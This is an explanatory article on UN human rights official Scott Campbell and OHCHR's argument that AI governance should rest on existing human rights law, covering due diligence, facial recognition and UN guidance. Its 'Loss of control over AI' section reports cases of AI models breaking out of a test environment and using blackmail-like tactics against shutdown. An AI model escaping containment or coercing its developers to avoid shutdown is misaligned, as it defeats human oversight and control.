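# Scott Campbell's case for basing AI governance on human rights law

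## Who is Scott Campbell, and what is a human rights-based approach to AI?

Scott Campbell is a UN human rights official who led work on digital technology at the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), also known as UN Human Rights, from 2018 or earlier until at least 2024. In that post he presented OHCHR's position, set out in several reports, that governments don't need a new set of values for artificial intelligence (AI) because they already have duties under international human rights law towards the people AI systems affect. The practical part of this position is human rights due diligence, in which an organisation identifies and addresses the harm it may do to people's rights.

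A human rights-based approach to governing a technology, as officials use the term, starts from existing human rights duties and builds in accountability, non-discrimination, remedy and participation by the people affected. Campbell did not invent it. He nearly always spoke about it on behalf of OHCHR, so his personal views are hard to tell apart from the office's.

### From Central Africa to Silicon Valley

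Campbell came to technology after a long career in human rights fieldwork. A US and Irish national, he first went to Central Africa as a Peace Corps volunteer, serving in the Central African Republic from 1987 to 1989, according to a biography published by the technology analyst firm Constellation Research. He worked for two decades with non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Law Group, and ran programmes on four continents. From 2011 to 2014 he represented the High Commissioner in the Democratic Republic of Congo. He also headed OHCHR's Africa section in Geneva, where he was responsible for the office's field presences in West and Central Africa. He spent a total of eleven years living and working in Central Africa. He has master's degrees in international affairs and public health from Columbia University.

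Campbell's years in Congo probably matter for his later work. The UN's first human rights due diligence policy, which covers UN support to non-UN security forces, took effect in 2011, the year he started there. A large UN peacekeeping mission was working alongside the national army, so he would have known due diligence as a practical tool for peacekeepers well before anyone asked him to apply it to software.

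OHCHR then assigned him its work on technology and human rights in the Silicon Valley area, near the companies whose products it wanted to influence. By 2024 his title was Tech and Human Rights Team Leader.

He seems to have left that job by the spring of 2025. On 20 April 2025, the Colombian outlet Análisis Urbano (2025) reported that Scott Campbell, the new representative of the High Commissioner in Colombia, was about to make his first trip in the country, to Cali and Santander de Quilichao. Semana's *ONU Derechos Humanos le pide al Estado colombiano garantizar los derechos* (2026) shows him still in the post on 9 October 2026, when he called on the Colombian state to guarantee victims' rights after visiting communities. This is very probably the same man, since the name, the employer, the fluent Spanish and the earlier service as a country representative all match.

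### What OHCHR can and cannot do

OHCHR is part of the UN Secretariat and gets its mandate from the General Assembly. According to the Geneva Internet Platform's profile of the office, it advises governments on how to meet their human rights obligations and helps them build the capacity to do so. It is also the secretariat of the Human Rights Council, the UN body of 47 elected states that debates human rights and commissions reports. It fills the same role for the ten treaty bodies, committees of independent experts who monitor how states carry out the core human rights treaties.

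Much of OHCHR's influence on technology comes through its reports. In 2021, then High Commissioner Michelle Bachelet presented a report on AI and privacy to the Council. She called for a ban on AI applications that are incompatible with human rights law, and for a moratorium on the sale and use of systems that pose serious risks until adequate safeguards exist. Through its B-Tech project, OHCHR also works with technology companies, investors and civil society groups on what human rights standards mean for their business. It has intervened directly in legislative debates too, for example with an open letter on the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

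No state had to follow Bachelet's call. OHCHR cannot pass a law, fine a company or order a police force to switch off a facial recognition system. Parliaments, regulators and courts have those powers, and OHCHR depends on them to take up its advice. The same limit applied to everything Campbell proposed while he worked on technology. He could argue that a rule already bound a government, but he could not enforce it.

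### Human rights law and the duties of states

International human rights law is the body of treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. A treaty binds the states that have joined it. Customary rules come from what states consistently do and accept as law, and they bind states more generally.

Privacy is an example of how existing human rights law applies to AI. In the UN report on AI and privacy (2021) that Bachelet presented, OHCHR traced the right to article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Declaration, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948, is not a treaty, but the Covenant is, and states that have ratified it must comply with article 17. Neither text mentions AI, but both protect people against arbitrary interference with their privacy,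 whether by an officer opening letters or a program sorting millions of faces.

This is what OHCHR meant when it wrote in its *GDC submission* that "States are already legally bound by these standards". The submission was a contribution to the Global Digital Compact, the non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. The sentence is generally correct, but each government's exact obligations depend on which treaties it has joined.

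The duty to respect concerns what a state does itself. A common example is predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast from past records where crime will occur or who will commit it. If the records reflect years of heavy policing in minority districts, the forecasts can send officers back to the same streets, and the state itself is then discriminating. *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, an interview published by the UN's regional information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), lists predictive policing and biometric recognition among the ways AI can deepen existing inequality.

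Under the duty to protect, a state must guard people against harm by others, including companies. Suppose a firm sells employers a hiring program that marks down applicants from an ethnic minority. Even if the government neither wrote the program nor uses it, it needs laws and regulators that can stop the practice. In a June 2026 study, OHCHR applied this duty to developers, deployers, data brokers and infrastructure providers, according to *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

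The duty to fulfil requires governments to take active steps so that people can enjoy their rights in practice. For instance, a government that moves welfare claims onto an automated system must ensure that people without internet access can still claim, and it may have to pay for offices and staff to help them.

All of these duties can apply to a single purchase. Public bodies often buy AI from private companies, and CADE reports OHCHR's concern that procurement rules may lack binding human rights standards. A ministry that buys a system to assess benefit claims must not violate claimants' rights with it, must keep the supplier under control, and must ensure that people who qualify for benefits receive them.

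### Why companies have a "responsibility"

Human rights treaties bind states, and a technology company cannot join one. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address this problem. The Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011, and they have three parts:

- **The state duty to protect.** Governments must protect people against human rights abuses by businesses, through law, regulation and enforcement.
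- **The corporate responsibility to respect.** Companies should avoid harming people's rights and should deal with the harm in which they are involved.
- **Access to remedy.** People who suffer harm should be able to obtain redress, through the courts or through other complaint procedures.

OHCHR has since applied the same scheme to AI companies. According to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, it recommended that states adopt regulation, require companies to carry out due diligence throughout the AI lifecycle, and ensure effective remedies for violations. The lifecycle covers every stage of a system, from conception and design through purchase and use to withdrawal.

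The choice of "responsibility" for companies and "duty" for states is deliberate. A state violates international law if it breaks a treaty it has ratified, but a company that ignores the Guiding Principles does not, because they are soft law, meaning agreed international standards that are not legally binding in themselves. The company may lose customers, investors or public contracts, or it may face no consequences. If a parliament writes due diligence into statute, however, the company has a legal obligation under national law. Volker Türk, Bachelet's successor as High Commissioner, argued in an October 2023 statement that such laws could be a "game changer" (*Türk calls for accountability for business-related human rights harms*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2023).

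Remedy is a weak point in practice. In a 2025 report to the Council, the UN Working Group on business and human rights warned that states and businesses were adopting AI rapidly and mostly without regulation, while existing remedy mechanisms were "struggling to keep up".

Campbell's work repeatedly uses a term from this framework, "human rights due diligence". This is a continuing process in which an organisation identifies the harm its activities do or may do to people's rights, prevents or reduces that harm, tracks whether the measures work, and reports the results. It covers risks to other people, unlike due diligence in a company takeover, which covers risks to the buyer.

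A human rights impact assessment is a study of how one system or project, such as face recognition at a border crossing, affects people's rights. An organisation does one as part of due diligence and should revisit it when the system or its use changes.

Much of this vocabulary was originally meant for companies. States' obligations on AI have received comparatively little attention, and OHCHR set out to fill that gap with its June 2026 study, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

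### Campbell's public record

Five public appearances between 2018 and 2024 make up the known record of Campbell's technology work, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Date | Occasion | What survives of his part |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2018 | Event on the digital future | Programme listing |
| 30 November 2022 | Internet Governance Forum | Transcript from live captions |
| 10 October 2023 | Internet Governance Forum | Transcript and machine-written summary |
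| 1–2 July 2024 | Human Rights Council | Summary by a third party, with links to UN video |
| 2024 | UN Global Compact summit | Speaker listing |

Campbell's 2018 appearance fell on the seventieth anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Constellation Research (2018) lists a ten-minute talk by him and a live stream on YouTube. The listing gives no title or abstract for the talk, so it is evidence of his role but not of his arguments.

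The best record of Campbell's own words comes from the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting on internet policy for governments, companies and civil society. He joined by video link in 2022 and 2023, both times to discuss the due diligence guidance that OHCHR was drafting for the UN's own use of digital technology. In IGF's *Technology and Human Rights Due Diligence at the UN* (2022), his colleague Peggy Hicks introduced him as the person who "leads our digital rights and tech work". He spent most of his time on procedure, including the comments on the latest draft and the committees that would consider the next one. He said he wanted the guidance to be "really practical, useful and used". He ended by saying that the UN Secretary-General had told OHCHR to consult the people most affected by the UN's use of technology. These quotations come from captions, which may contain small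 errors in wording.

A year later he told the forum that the drafting had been slow but useful, because it had let his office discuss human rights with UN bodies that had little experience of the subject. Digital Watch's record of that session, *Technology and Human Rights Due Diligence at the UN* (2023), needs to be read with some care, because its summary is machine-generated and its transcript attributes to Campbell a few lines that Hicks spoke while introducing him.

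Campbell did not mention AI in either of his opening statements at the forum. Other speakers raised it in 2022, including Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, who warned that data-driven AI systems may work differently at full scale than they did in a trial. The transcripts are therefore good evidence of how Campbell thought an institution should go about due diligence, but not of his views on AI in particular.

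The main source for Campbell's case on AI is his presentation to the Human Rights Council in July 2024. In resolution 53/29, the Council had asked OHCHR to map the UN's human rights work on new digital technologies, including AI, and to identify gaps. The resulting report, which Campbell presented to the states, is reproduced in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 HRC Study Guide* (2025), a guide for student simulations of the UN. Geneva Centre, a non-governmental organisation, published notes on the presentation as *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024). According to these notes, human rights law supplies the necessary guardrails, and the gaps in protection come from poor implementation. This is the core of the case associated with Campbell, but the wording is a note-taker's paraphrase, and he was presenting his office's report. The recordings on UN Web TV are a better source for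 his exact words.

The UN Global Compact, the UN's initiative for responsible business, listed Campbell as a speaker at its 2024 summit. Its entry includes his title and a short biography, but not what he said.

His known appearances on AI end there. OHCHR submitted its new study of human rights obligations across the technology lifecycle to the Human Rights Council's June and July 2026 session. CADE's *Human Rights Council (HRC) 62nd session* lists the study as A/HRC/62/33. The UN's speaker list (2026) for the session names Hicks as the presenter of the office's thematic reports and does not include Campbell.

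## Why does he want human rights law, and not ethics principles, as the basis?

In the mapping report that Campbell presented to the Human Rights Council in July 2024, OHCHR concludes that people lack protection from digital technologies, including AI, because governments and companies do not carry out the duties and responsibilities they already have. If OHCHR is right, an ethics charter adds a weak commitment to a stronger one that states have not yet met.

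Campbell's opinion of ethics principles is unknown. The surviving texts of his appearances contain no criticism of them or of companies' voluntary commitments, although the UN's recording of the July 2024 debate might contain some. His colleagues and some outside groups have made that criticism publicly, and most of the reasoning comes from OHCHR.

### A failure to carry out existing duties

Geneva Centre's notes on Campbell's presentation closely match the report. In the text that WFUNA reprints, OHCHR attributed any shortfall in protection to "gaps in implementation". In its view, human rights standards already set out what both governments and companies must do.

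A welfare office might stop people's payments because a program has flagged them as likely fraudsters. If the country has joined the treaty on economic and social rights, it already owes them social security without discrimination. In this example, they go without money because nobody tested the program, no official can reverse its decisions, and an appeal takes two years. An auditor and a faster appeal would change this, but a national statement on responsible AI would not.

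OHCHR reached its conclusion by surveying the work of the UN's own human rights bodies. It counted at least 135 reports in which independent experts appointed by the Council had discussed digitalisation, on subjects including spyware and schooling. The survey is good evidence that lawyers can apply old rights to new technology, but weaker evidence that no rule is missing, because it will tend to miss problems the UN has not yet tackled.

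In the mapping report, OHCHR also conceded that a short UN recommendation to regulate social media may not tell a government how to do so without damaging free expression. It found that the UN lacked the staff to give detailed advice on draft laws, and it recommended an advisory service. Calling this an implementation problem understates it, because a government that doesn't know what its duty requires of a particular system has no rule it can apply.

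### From consent to remedy

The first argument for law over ethics is that governments have already consented to it. A government that has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has agreed to protect privacy, so nobody needs to persuade it to adopt that value. The UN Human Rights Council has affirmed since 2012 that people have the same rights online as offline. It did so again in resolution 54/21 of October 2023, where it noted that automated decisions made online can affect people's rights offline. During the July 2024 debate, the UK government asked for the Global Digital Compact to reinforce the same principle (*UN Human Rights Council 56*).

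Consent is less uniform than these statements suggest. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, but China signed it in 1998 and has never ratified it. Many of the leading AI developers are in those two countries.

Human rights law also has settled tests. States may restrict many rights, including privacy and peaceful assembly, but only if the restriction passes all of the following:

- **Legality.** A clear, public law must authorise the measure and limit officials' discretion.
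- **Legitimate aim.** The state must be pursuing a purpose that human rights law accepts, such as public safety.
- **Necessity.** The measure must serve that purpose, and no less intrusive measure would do.
- **Proportionality.** The benefit must justify the harm to people's rights, including the rights of bystanders.

The treaties do not state all of this explicitly. Article 17 of the Covenant forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, and UN bodies have interpreted "arbitrary" to cover interference that is unnecessary or disproportionate. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no restriction at all, so the tests do not apply to them.

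A treaty also establishes who is responsible for a violation, so a government cannot avoid blame by pointing to a supplier's software. In one resolution on new technologies, the UN Human Rights Council called states "the primary duty-bearers".

The last step is an effective remedy, which article 2 of the Covenant requires states to give victims, usually through a national court or complaints body. If that fails, a person may be able to complain to the Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the Covenant, but only if their state has accepted the procedure. The United States, China and the United Kingdom have not accepted it. The Committee also cannot enforce its findings.

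Volker Türk, the High Commissioner, made the general case at Stanford University in February 2024, when he called the human rights framework "the one cross-cutting set of laws we have in place" for challenges of this size (Stanford HAI, *Where Generative AI Meets Human Rights*, 2024). The argument is as much practical as moral, because governments would need years to negotiate a replacement and might settle on something weaker.

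### Facial recognition at a demonstration

Suppose a police force wants to film a demonstration of 20,000 people, scan every face, and compare each one with a watchlist of 300, some wanted for serious assaults and others for unpaid fines.

A police force that has adopted a principle of "fairness" would probably begin with error rates. If the software wrongly matched Black demonstrators more often than white ones, the force would ask the supplier to correct it. Once the rates were close, the force could honestly call the system fair. A critic might reply that fairness forbids the police to single out one political movement, and an officer might answer that scanning everybody is the fairest method. The principle doesn't settle which of them is right, or whether the police should scan the crowd at all. Better accuracy can even make matters worse, because it helps the police identify people who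 would rather protest anonymously.

A judge applying human rights law would first ask whether the police have legal authority to do this. If the force relies on a general policing power and chooses the watchlist as it likes, the plan probably fails on legality, however accurate the software is. If parliament has passed a specific statute, the judge would then look at the aim of the scan. Finding a man wanted for a stabbing is legitimate, but compiling a list of who attended is not. Officers carrying photographs might find the few serious suspects, which would make the scan unnecessary. Scanning 20,000 faces to collect unpaid fines is disproportionate, especially since some people will stay at home if they expect it.

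Tim Engelhardt, a colleague of Campbell's at OHCHR, raised this effect on protest at a December 2023 session on AI and human rights. He warned that facial recognition at assemblies can encroach on freedom of assembly, according to Digital Watch's *AI for Humanity* (2023), a machine-written record of the session.

The police plan would therefore fail in its original form, but a narrower one might succeed. Parliament could, for example, allow the police to use a camera at one station entrance for two hours to look for one armed suspect, and require them to delete everyone else's data immediately.

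British judges decided a similar case in 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged South Wales Police for using live facial recognition on a shopping street in Cardiff and at a protest he attended outside an arms fair. The Court of Appeal ruled that the police had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with his privacy had no adequate basis in law. It also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias by race or sex, but it rejected his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The force later revised its rules and resumed using the technology.

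The Bridges case partly supports OHCHR's argument. The legal tests produced a definite answer that a private citizen could enforce against the police. But the court set conditions for facial recognition rather than banning it, which will disappoint those who expect human rights law to rule out mass scanning. The court also treated bias as a legal matter, so a fairness check can be part of what the law requires.

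UN states have gone further in their resolutions than the British court did. ISHR, a Geneva group that supports human rights defenders, welcomed a resolution that calls on states to refrain from biometric mass surveillance and from using technologies they cannot operate in line with human rights law. Courts cannot enforce such a resolution directly, but lawyers can cite it when they argue about what a treaty means.

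### Ethics, pledges and law compared

| Type of standard | Who sets it | Who must comply | What an injured person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics principles | Governments, companies or professional bodies | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts them | Complain publicly |
| A company's own commitments | The company | The company, for as long as it chooses | Complain to the company |
| UN Guiding Principles | UN experts, with the Council's endorsement | No company, as a matter of law | Use a complaints procedure, if one exists |
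| Human rights treaties | States | States that have joined | Take the state to court or to an international body, where available |
| National laws on AI or due diligence | Parliaments | Companies and public bodies that the law covers | Go to a regulator or court, if the law allows it |

Ethics and law often differ less in what they require than in whether they can be enforced. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence includes a principle of proportionality and a provision against using AI for mass surveillance. A police force that followed the Recommendation would probably drop its plan to scan the demonstration, but if the force ignored it, the demonstrators could not sue for the breach.

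Ethics principles are still useful because engineers can adopt them in a week and they can cover bad conduct that violates nobody's rights. OHCHR's position doesn't require anyone to give them up. The complaint is that they are not enough by themselves. Digital Watch attributes this point to Mila Romanoff, another speaker at the December 2023 session.

Critics have been harsher about self-regulation by companies. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, wrote in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that developers of the most consequential systems have responsibilities that "voluntary self-regulation alone cannot discharge". Türk called voluntary self-regulation by frontier AI companies "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter of 14 September 2026, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential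 risks’* (2026).

### Does the argument work for companies?

Human rights treaties bind states, but companies build most AI. OHCHR addresses this through the duty to protect, under which a state that leaves a harmful company unregulated can itself breach human rights law. This works well when the government is willing and able to regulate the company, but badly for a user in Kenya harmed by a system from California, because lawyers disagree about how far a state's duties extend to people abroad.

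It also depends on governments that may be moving the other way. CoinGeek, a trade news site, reported that Türk had criticised some of them for rolling back laws that require companies to respect human rights. Peggy Hicks, Campbell's colleague at OHCHR, pointed out at the Stanford event that governments were also creating legal exceptions for national security and law enforcement, where the UN had wanted a pause. Stanford HAI quotes her as saying of the UN's warnings on this, "we've yet to make progress on that front."

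The objection that ethics principles are voluntary can also be made against the UN Guiding Principles, which OHCHR recommended in its submission on the Global Digital Compact as a "principled and pragmatic framework" for holding businesses accountable. The Guiding Principles are soft law, so a company that ignores them is usually in the same legal position as one that ignores its own ethics charter.

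OHCHR replies that a company cannot rewrite the Guiding Principles to suit itself, as it can its own charter, so outsiders have a fixed standard to judge it by. The office also says it never meant them to be used alone. The mapping report refers to a "smart mix of mandatory and voluntary measures", in which states turn parts of the framework, such as human rights due diligence, into law. Both replies are reasonable, but with the second OHCHR concedes the main point. Until a parliament acts, human rights law has a large advantage over ethics for a police force but only a small one for a software company.

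### Vague rights and missing rights

Rights are general, and they sometimes conflict. A platform that removes racist abuse protects some users from discrimination but may restrict the expression of others. Romanoff observed in the same December 2023 session that rights are universal but not absolute, so somebody has to balance them. Critics of ethics principles say that "fairness" can mean almost anything, and one could say something similar about "proportionality".

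The reply is that proportionality has a procedure and a body of past decisions. A judge must give reasons for a ruling, a higher court can overturn it, and later courts can follow it. This reduces disagreement but doesn't end it. In the Bridges case, the judges and the claimant applied the same test to the same cameras and disagreed about the result. The method is also slow, since a court usually rules only after someone has suffered harm and can afford to sue.

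A deeper objection is that some of the necessary rights may not exist yet. Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a former chair of the Human Rights Committee, has argued for an international AI bill of human rights. One right that may be missing is the right to a human decision-maker. The Covenant guarantees a hearing before a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal", but its drafters in the 1950s and 1960s had no reason to add that the tribunal must consist of people. If a government replaced its lower courts with an accurate and unbiased program, a lawyer could argue that this breaches the Covenant, but the argument would rest on interpretation unless the right were made explicit.

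OHCHR can answer that human rights law normally develops through interpretation. Treaty bodies publish general comments explaining what old articles mean in new conditions, which is faster than negotiating a treaty. Negotiating a new one also carries a risk, because governments hostile to existing rights would take part. Still, states have recognised new rights before. *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (2025), a white paper calling for a binding convention on AI and human rights, cites the Council's recognition of a right to a clean and healthy environment.

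Shany's argument does not refute the implementation-gap claim for most of today's harms, because biased hiring tools, wrongful benefit cuts and unlawful surveillance all fall under existing rights. But it does suggest that the word "any" in OHCHR's statement about protection gaps is too strong, because a right to a human decision is at best implied in current law, and a government could plausibly deny that it exists.

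### Loss of control over AI

Human rights law deals mainly with what people and institutions do to other people. It offers less guidance on an AI system that its developers can no longer control. Türk discussed this danger when he opened the Council's 63rd session on 7 September 2026. According to the rough transcript in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC 63* (2026), he said that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence, a fear he shared with "industry insiders". He called AI "too powerful" if it breaks out of a test environment or uses blackmail to stop its developers from switching it off.

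Both examples were real. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that OpenAI had confirmed in July that one of its models broke out of a test environment and reached the AI platform Hugging Face, and that evaluations from more than one laboratory had recorded blackmail-like behaviour. Türk did not explain how such failures could threaten humanity as a whole. His spokeswoman mentioned disruption to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*.

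Türk asked the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines that nobody may cross. He also called for independent verification and closer industry cooperation on security. A week later he sent his open letter to governments and AI developers, and warned that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change" (Jamaica Observer, *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*, 2026).

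These proposals resemble arms control more than human rights litigation. They are in tension with the 2024 report, because if states still need to agree on red lines, at least some of the necessary rules are missing. OHCHR could reply that red lines would put an existing duty into practice. The Human Rights Committee has said that the right to life obliges states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. A government that let a laboratory build a plainly dangerous system without supervision might well breach that duty.

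This reply shows where a duty to act could come from, but the Covenant does not specify what inspectors would need to know, such as which tests a model must pass or who can order a company to stop training it. Proportionality is also hard to apply when experts disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is negligible or one in ten. Remedies normally follow an injury, so they would come too late. For this problem, human rights law can justify regulation and limit how governments regulate, but engineers and security specialists would have to supply most of the content of the rules.

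Campbell does not discuss loss of control in any surviving record of his technology work. After his presentation, the Geneva Centre listed seven themes from the mapping report. One covers military technology, but loss of control is not among them. Campbell had very probably left the technology post well before Türk's speech.

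## How would human rights due diligence work across the life of an AI system?

Campbell's most detailed known work on applying human rights standards was the due diligence guidance for the UN's own use of digital technology. The Secretary-General asked OHCHR for it in 2020, and Campbell led the drafting. The fourth draft, OHCHR's *UN Secretary-General's Guidance on Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use* (2023), sets out the full method. It covers all digital technology and mentions AI only in passing, but an organisation could follow the same steps for an AI system.

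### The steps, applied to an AI system

Suppose an aid agency wants AI software to rank the families in a refugee camp by need, so that the poorest receive cash first.

The agency would begin by deciding who is responsible for the software's effects on people. OHCHR calls this step embedding, and it also includes checking which existing policies apply, training staff and getting visible support from senior managers. According to UNHCR's *Human rights due diligence*, the UN refugee agency's summary of a later version, someone should have overall responsibility. In the camp, that person should probably be the manager of the cash programme, because an IT department can keep the software running without knowing who has gone hungry.

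The agency would then identify how the software might harm people. OHCHR wants agencies to consult those affected, or credible representatives such as trade unions and civil society groups, and to read complaints, audits and press reports. Families in the camp may know, for example, that the registration records list husbands as heads of household, so widows are missing from the data.

The agency's response should depend on its part in the harm. If it shares families' data without proper safeguards, it causes the harm and should stop. If it gives biometric equipment to police who use it to persecute activists, it contributes to the harm, so it should stop supplying the equipment and press the police to end the persecution. If forced labourers made parts of the computers it buys, it is only linked to the harm, but it should still put pressure on the manufacturer. An agency that knows of such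 a link and does nothing may, over time, become a contributor.

Few agencies can deal with every risk at once, so OHCHR tells them to rank risks by severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether delay would make it harder to put right. Likelihood matters only when several risks are equally severe, whereas ordinary risk management usually weighs likelihood and severity together.

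In the camp, a ranking error might delay payments to 2,000 families by a month, while a data leak might show an armed group where 60 people who fled from it now live. The agency should probably address the risk of a leak first, even if the error is far more likely, because a leak could get people killed, which can't be remedied the way a late payment can. A weakness of this method is that OHCHR provides no scale for weighing the gravity of a harm against the number of people affected, so two careful teams could rank the same risks differently.

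Acting on a risk often means pressing a supplier. The agency could refuse to sign a contract until the software company discloses error rates for widows and other groups, or join other buyers in demanding them. OHCHR advises agencies to build this leverage early, since a supplier has less reason to cooperate once it has the contract. If pressure fails, the agency should consider ending the relationship, but only after checking how that would affect the people it serves. If nothing can be done about a harm, OHCHR says the agency "should consider not proceeding", which leaves the decision to the agency.

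Staff could track whether the measures work by visiting a random sample of families and comparing what they find with the software's ranking. The agency should also communicate what it is doing, although OHCHR does not insist on a formal report. A family near the bottom of the list needs to know that software put it there and how to complain.

### From design to withdrawal

For the ranking software, the steps might look like this at each stage of the lifecycle:

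| Stage | Possible problem | What the agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The data leave out widows | Consult families and correct the records |
| Purchase | The supplier reuses refugees' data | Check its record and restrict data use in the contract |
| Deployment | Staff follow the ranking without question | Start small, let staff overrule the software and open a complaints channel |
| Later change | The supplier replaces the AI model | Assess the new model before accepting it |
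| Withdrawal | The supplier keeps a copy of the data | Require deletion and proof of it |

A human rights impact assessment is one way to carry out the identification step. The best time to do one is before purchase, when the agency can still back out at little cost. Routine purchases such as laptops do not need one. Due diligence also requires acting on the findings, so an agency that discovers the risk of a leak and only files the report has not done it.

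Later changes are a particular problem with AI because a supplier can replace a model remotely without selling the agency anything new. The agency can reassess the system in time only if the contract requires the supplier to announce the change.

### How OHCHR drafted the guidance

By November 2022 Campbell's team was on its third draft. Catie Shavin, the consultant leading the drafting, said fifteen stakeholders had commented on it, mainly from within the UN. Campbell told the IGF session that month that he hoped to finish in the first part of 2023. OHCHR circulated a fourth draft in July 2023, and in October the team was working on a fifth, which Shavin expected to be very similar to the fourth.

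Campbell described the consultation as broad and said it included governments, technology companies and civil society. In 2022, a participant from Zambia asked how far OHCHR had consulted women and marginalised groups in the global South. In his closing remarks, Campbell thanked the digital rights group Access Now, whose network of partners had helped his office meet the people most affected. He was short of time and didn't say who these people were or what they had changed. There is therefore better public evidence that OHCHR consulted UN agencies than that it consulted refugees.

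Part of the delay came from a second negotiation, over the UN's binding 2011 policy on support to security forces. Under that policy, a peacekeeping mission must withhold support from an army unit if there is a real risk that the unit will commit grave violations. The UN was studying whether to extend the policy to its other work. Campbell said at the 2023 IGF session that the non-binding technology guidance had to fit within this broader policy. The Secretary-General's Executive Committee, a group of senior UN officials, agreed on the outline of the broader policy in June 2023.

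Campbell said the Executive Committee would consider the technology guidance next, after which the Secretary-General might pass it to the heads of all UN organisations. The UN had very probably issued it by May 2025, when a UN expert group cited it as the Secretary-General's guidance. The date of adoption is unclear, and so is whether the heads of the other organisations endorsed it. OHCHR's *Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use* (2025), which appears to be the later text, ties the guidance to the principles that the committee agreed in June 2023. (The 2025 date is when another website posted it.)

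There is little evidence that staff use the guidance. UNHCR includes it in an online toolkit, where staff can find it, but this doesn't show that they follow it. The best evidence comes from a trial of an earlier draft.

### The refugee agency's trial

In January 2023, UNHCR brought together staff from different departments to test the third draft on case studies from its field operations. Nicholas Oakeshott, its senior policy officer for digital protection, described the exercise at the 2023 forum. Due diligence experts from elsewhere in the UN took part, and the law firm DLA Piper gave free advice based on its work with companies.

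One case study was about using social media to inform people on the move, for instance about how to avoid traffickers who advertise jobs or accommodation online. The case did not involve AI, but an AI service can also help people and expose them to harm at the same time. In its fourth draft, OHCHR similarly warns that social media outreach to displaced people may involve collecting data that others then use to target them.

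After the exercise, one of UNHCR's regional bureaus assembled another team to carry out a full risk assessment of the social media work. Oakeshott said this led to "some quite important adjustments" and a decision to write more established guidance for such services. He did not say what the adjustments were.

The trial suggests that the draft could prompt an agency to reconsider and change a real project. But Oakeshott was reporting on his own organisation, and he gave no figures on whether refugees were safer afterwards. The team also had time, outside lawyers and extra funding, which a field office in an emergency would not have. He said UNHCR would next consider the draft when assessing its approach to AI, including generative AI.

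### Objections from inside and outside the UN

Some UN bodies commenting on the second draft had asked for exemptions because they feared due diligence would slow urgent work. Oakeshott warned in 2022 that UNHCR might have to choose between using a particular technology or supplier and not delivering lifesaving aid at all.

In the fourth draft, OHCHR proposes assessing a technology before an emergency, so that staff only need a quick check when one occurs. If there was no earlier assessment, an agency may go ahead when it judges that the benefits outweigh the unknown risks, but it should do an impact assessment as soon as possible afterwards. Assessing afterwards is reasonable for a chatbot that staff can switch off, but much less reassuring for iris scans, because the agency may hold a million people's data by the time the assessment starts. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now similarly said in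 2023 that UNHCR's biometric registration of refugees had become hard to challenge once it existed on a mass scale.

Fatafta also wanted independent assessors. Companies had told her organisation to trust their internal assessments, even where the organisation could see a clear danger to human rights. Ana Cristina Ruelas of UNESCO asked who would choose an independent assessor for a UN agency whose member states disagree with each other. Fatafta suggested specialist companies or civil society groups, with local organisations helping them reach the right people. Oakeshott replied that UN auditors already review agencies and that outside experts help with data protection assessments, but that "the jury is still out" on going further. An outside assessor would also have a reason to be lenient if it depended on the agency for its next contract.

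The guidance also has no means of enforcement. Fatafta said that field offices sometimes ignore rules that headquarters takes seriously. Quintin Chou-Lambert, from the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, accepted that the guidance could not guarantee results and said each UN body would have to write it into its own purchasing procedures, checklists and audits. Oakeshott expected auditors to be able to check compliance once the UN had adopted the broader binding policy.

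Fatafta complained that UN agencies did not explain why they chose particular suppliers, such as the data analytics firm Palantir. Peggy Hicks answered that the agencies could often fund digital projects only through partnerships with companies. Her answer exposes a problem with the advice on leverage, because an agency that receives software as a gift cannot threaten to stop paying for it.

Peter Micek, also of Access Now, told the 2022 session that the UN had needed such guidance 20 years earlier, since some of its policies on biometrics dated from the early 2000s. Hicks agreed that the guidance was overdue. Agencies could still apply it to systems they already run, but would find it hard to undo what those systems have done with people's data.

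### What changes for companies and buyers

UN Today reports that OHCHR's B-Tech project helps participating technology companies interpret human rights standards and gives them a neutral place to discuss problems. A company can contribute to a harm even when a customer or another third party commits it with the company's product, according to *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of a B-Tech paper.

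A developer that sells face recognition to a police force it knows is tracking journalists would therefore have to act. Unlike a buyer, the developer can alter the product, restrict the licence or refuse the sale. Joining B-Tech is voluntary, however, and the companies most willing to join may need it least.

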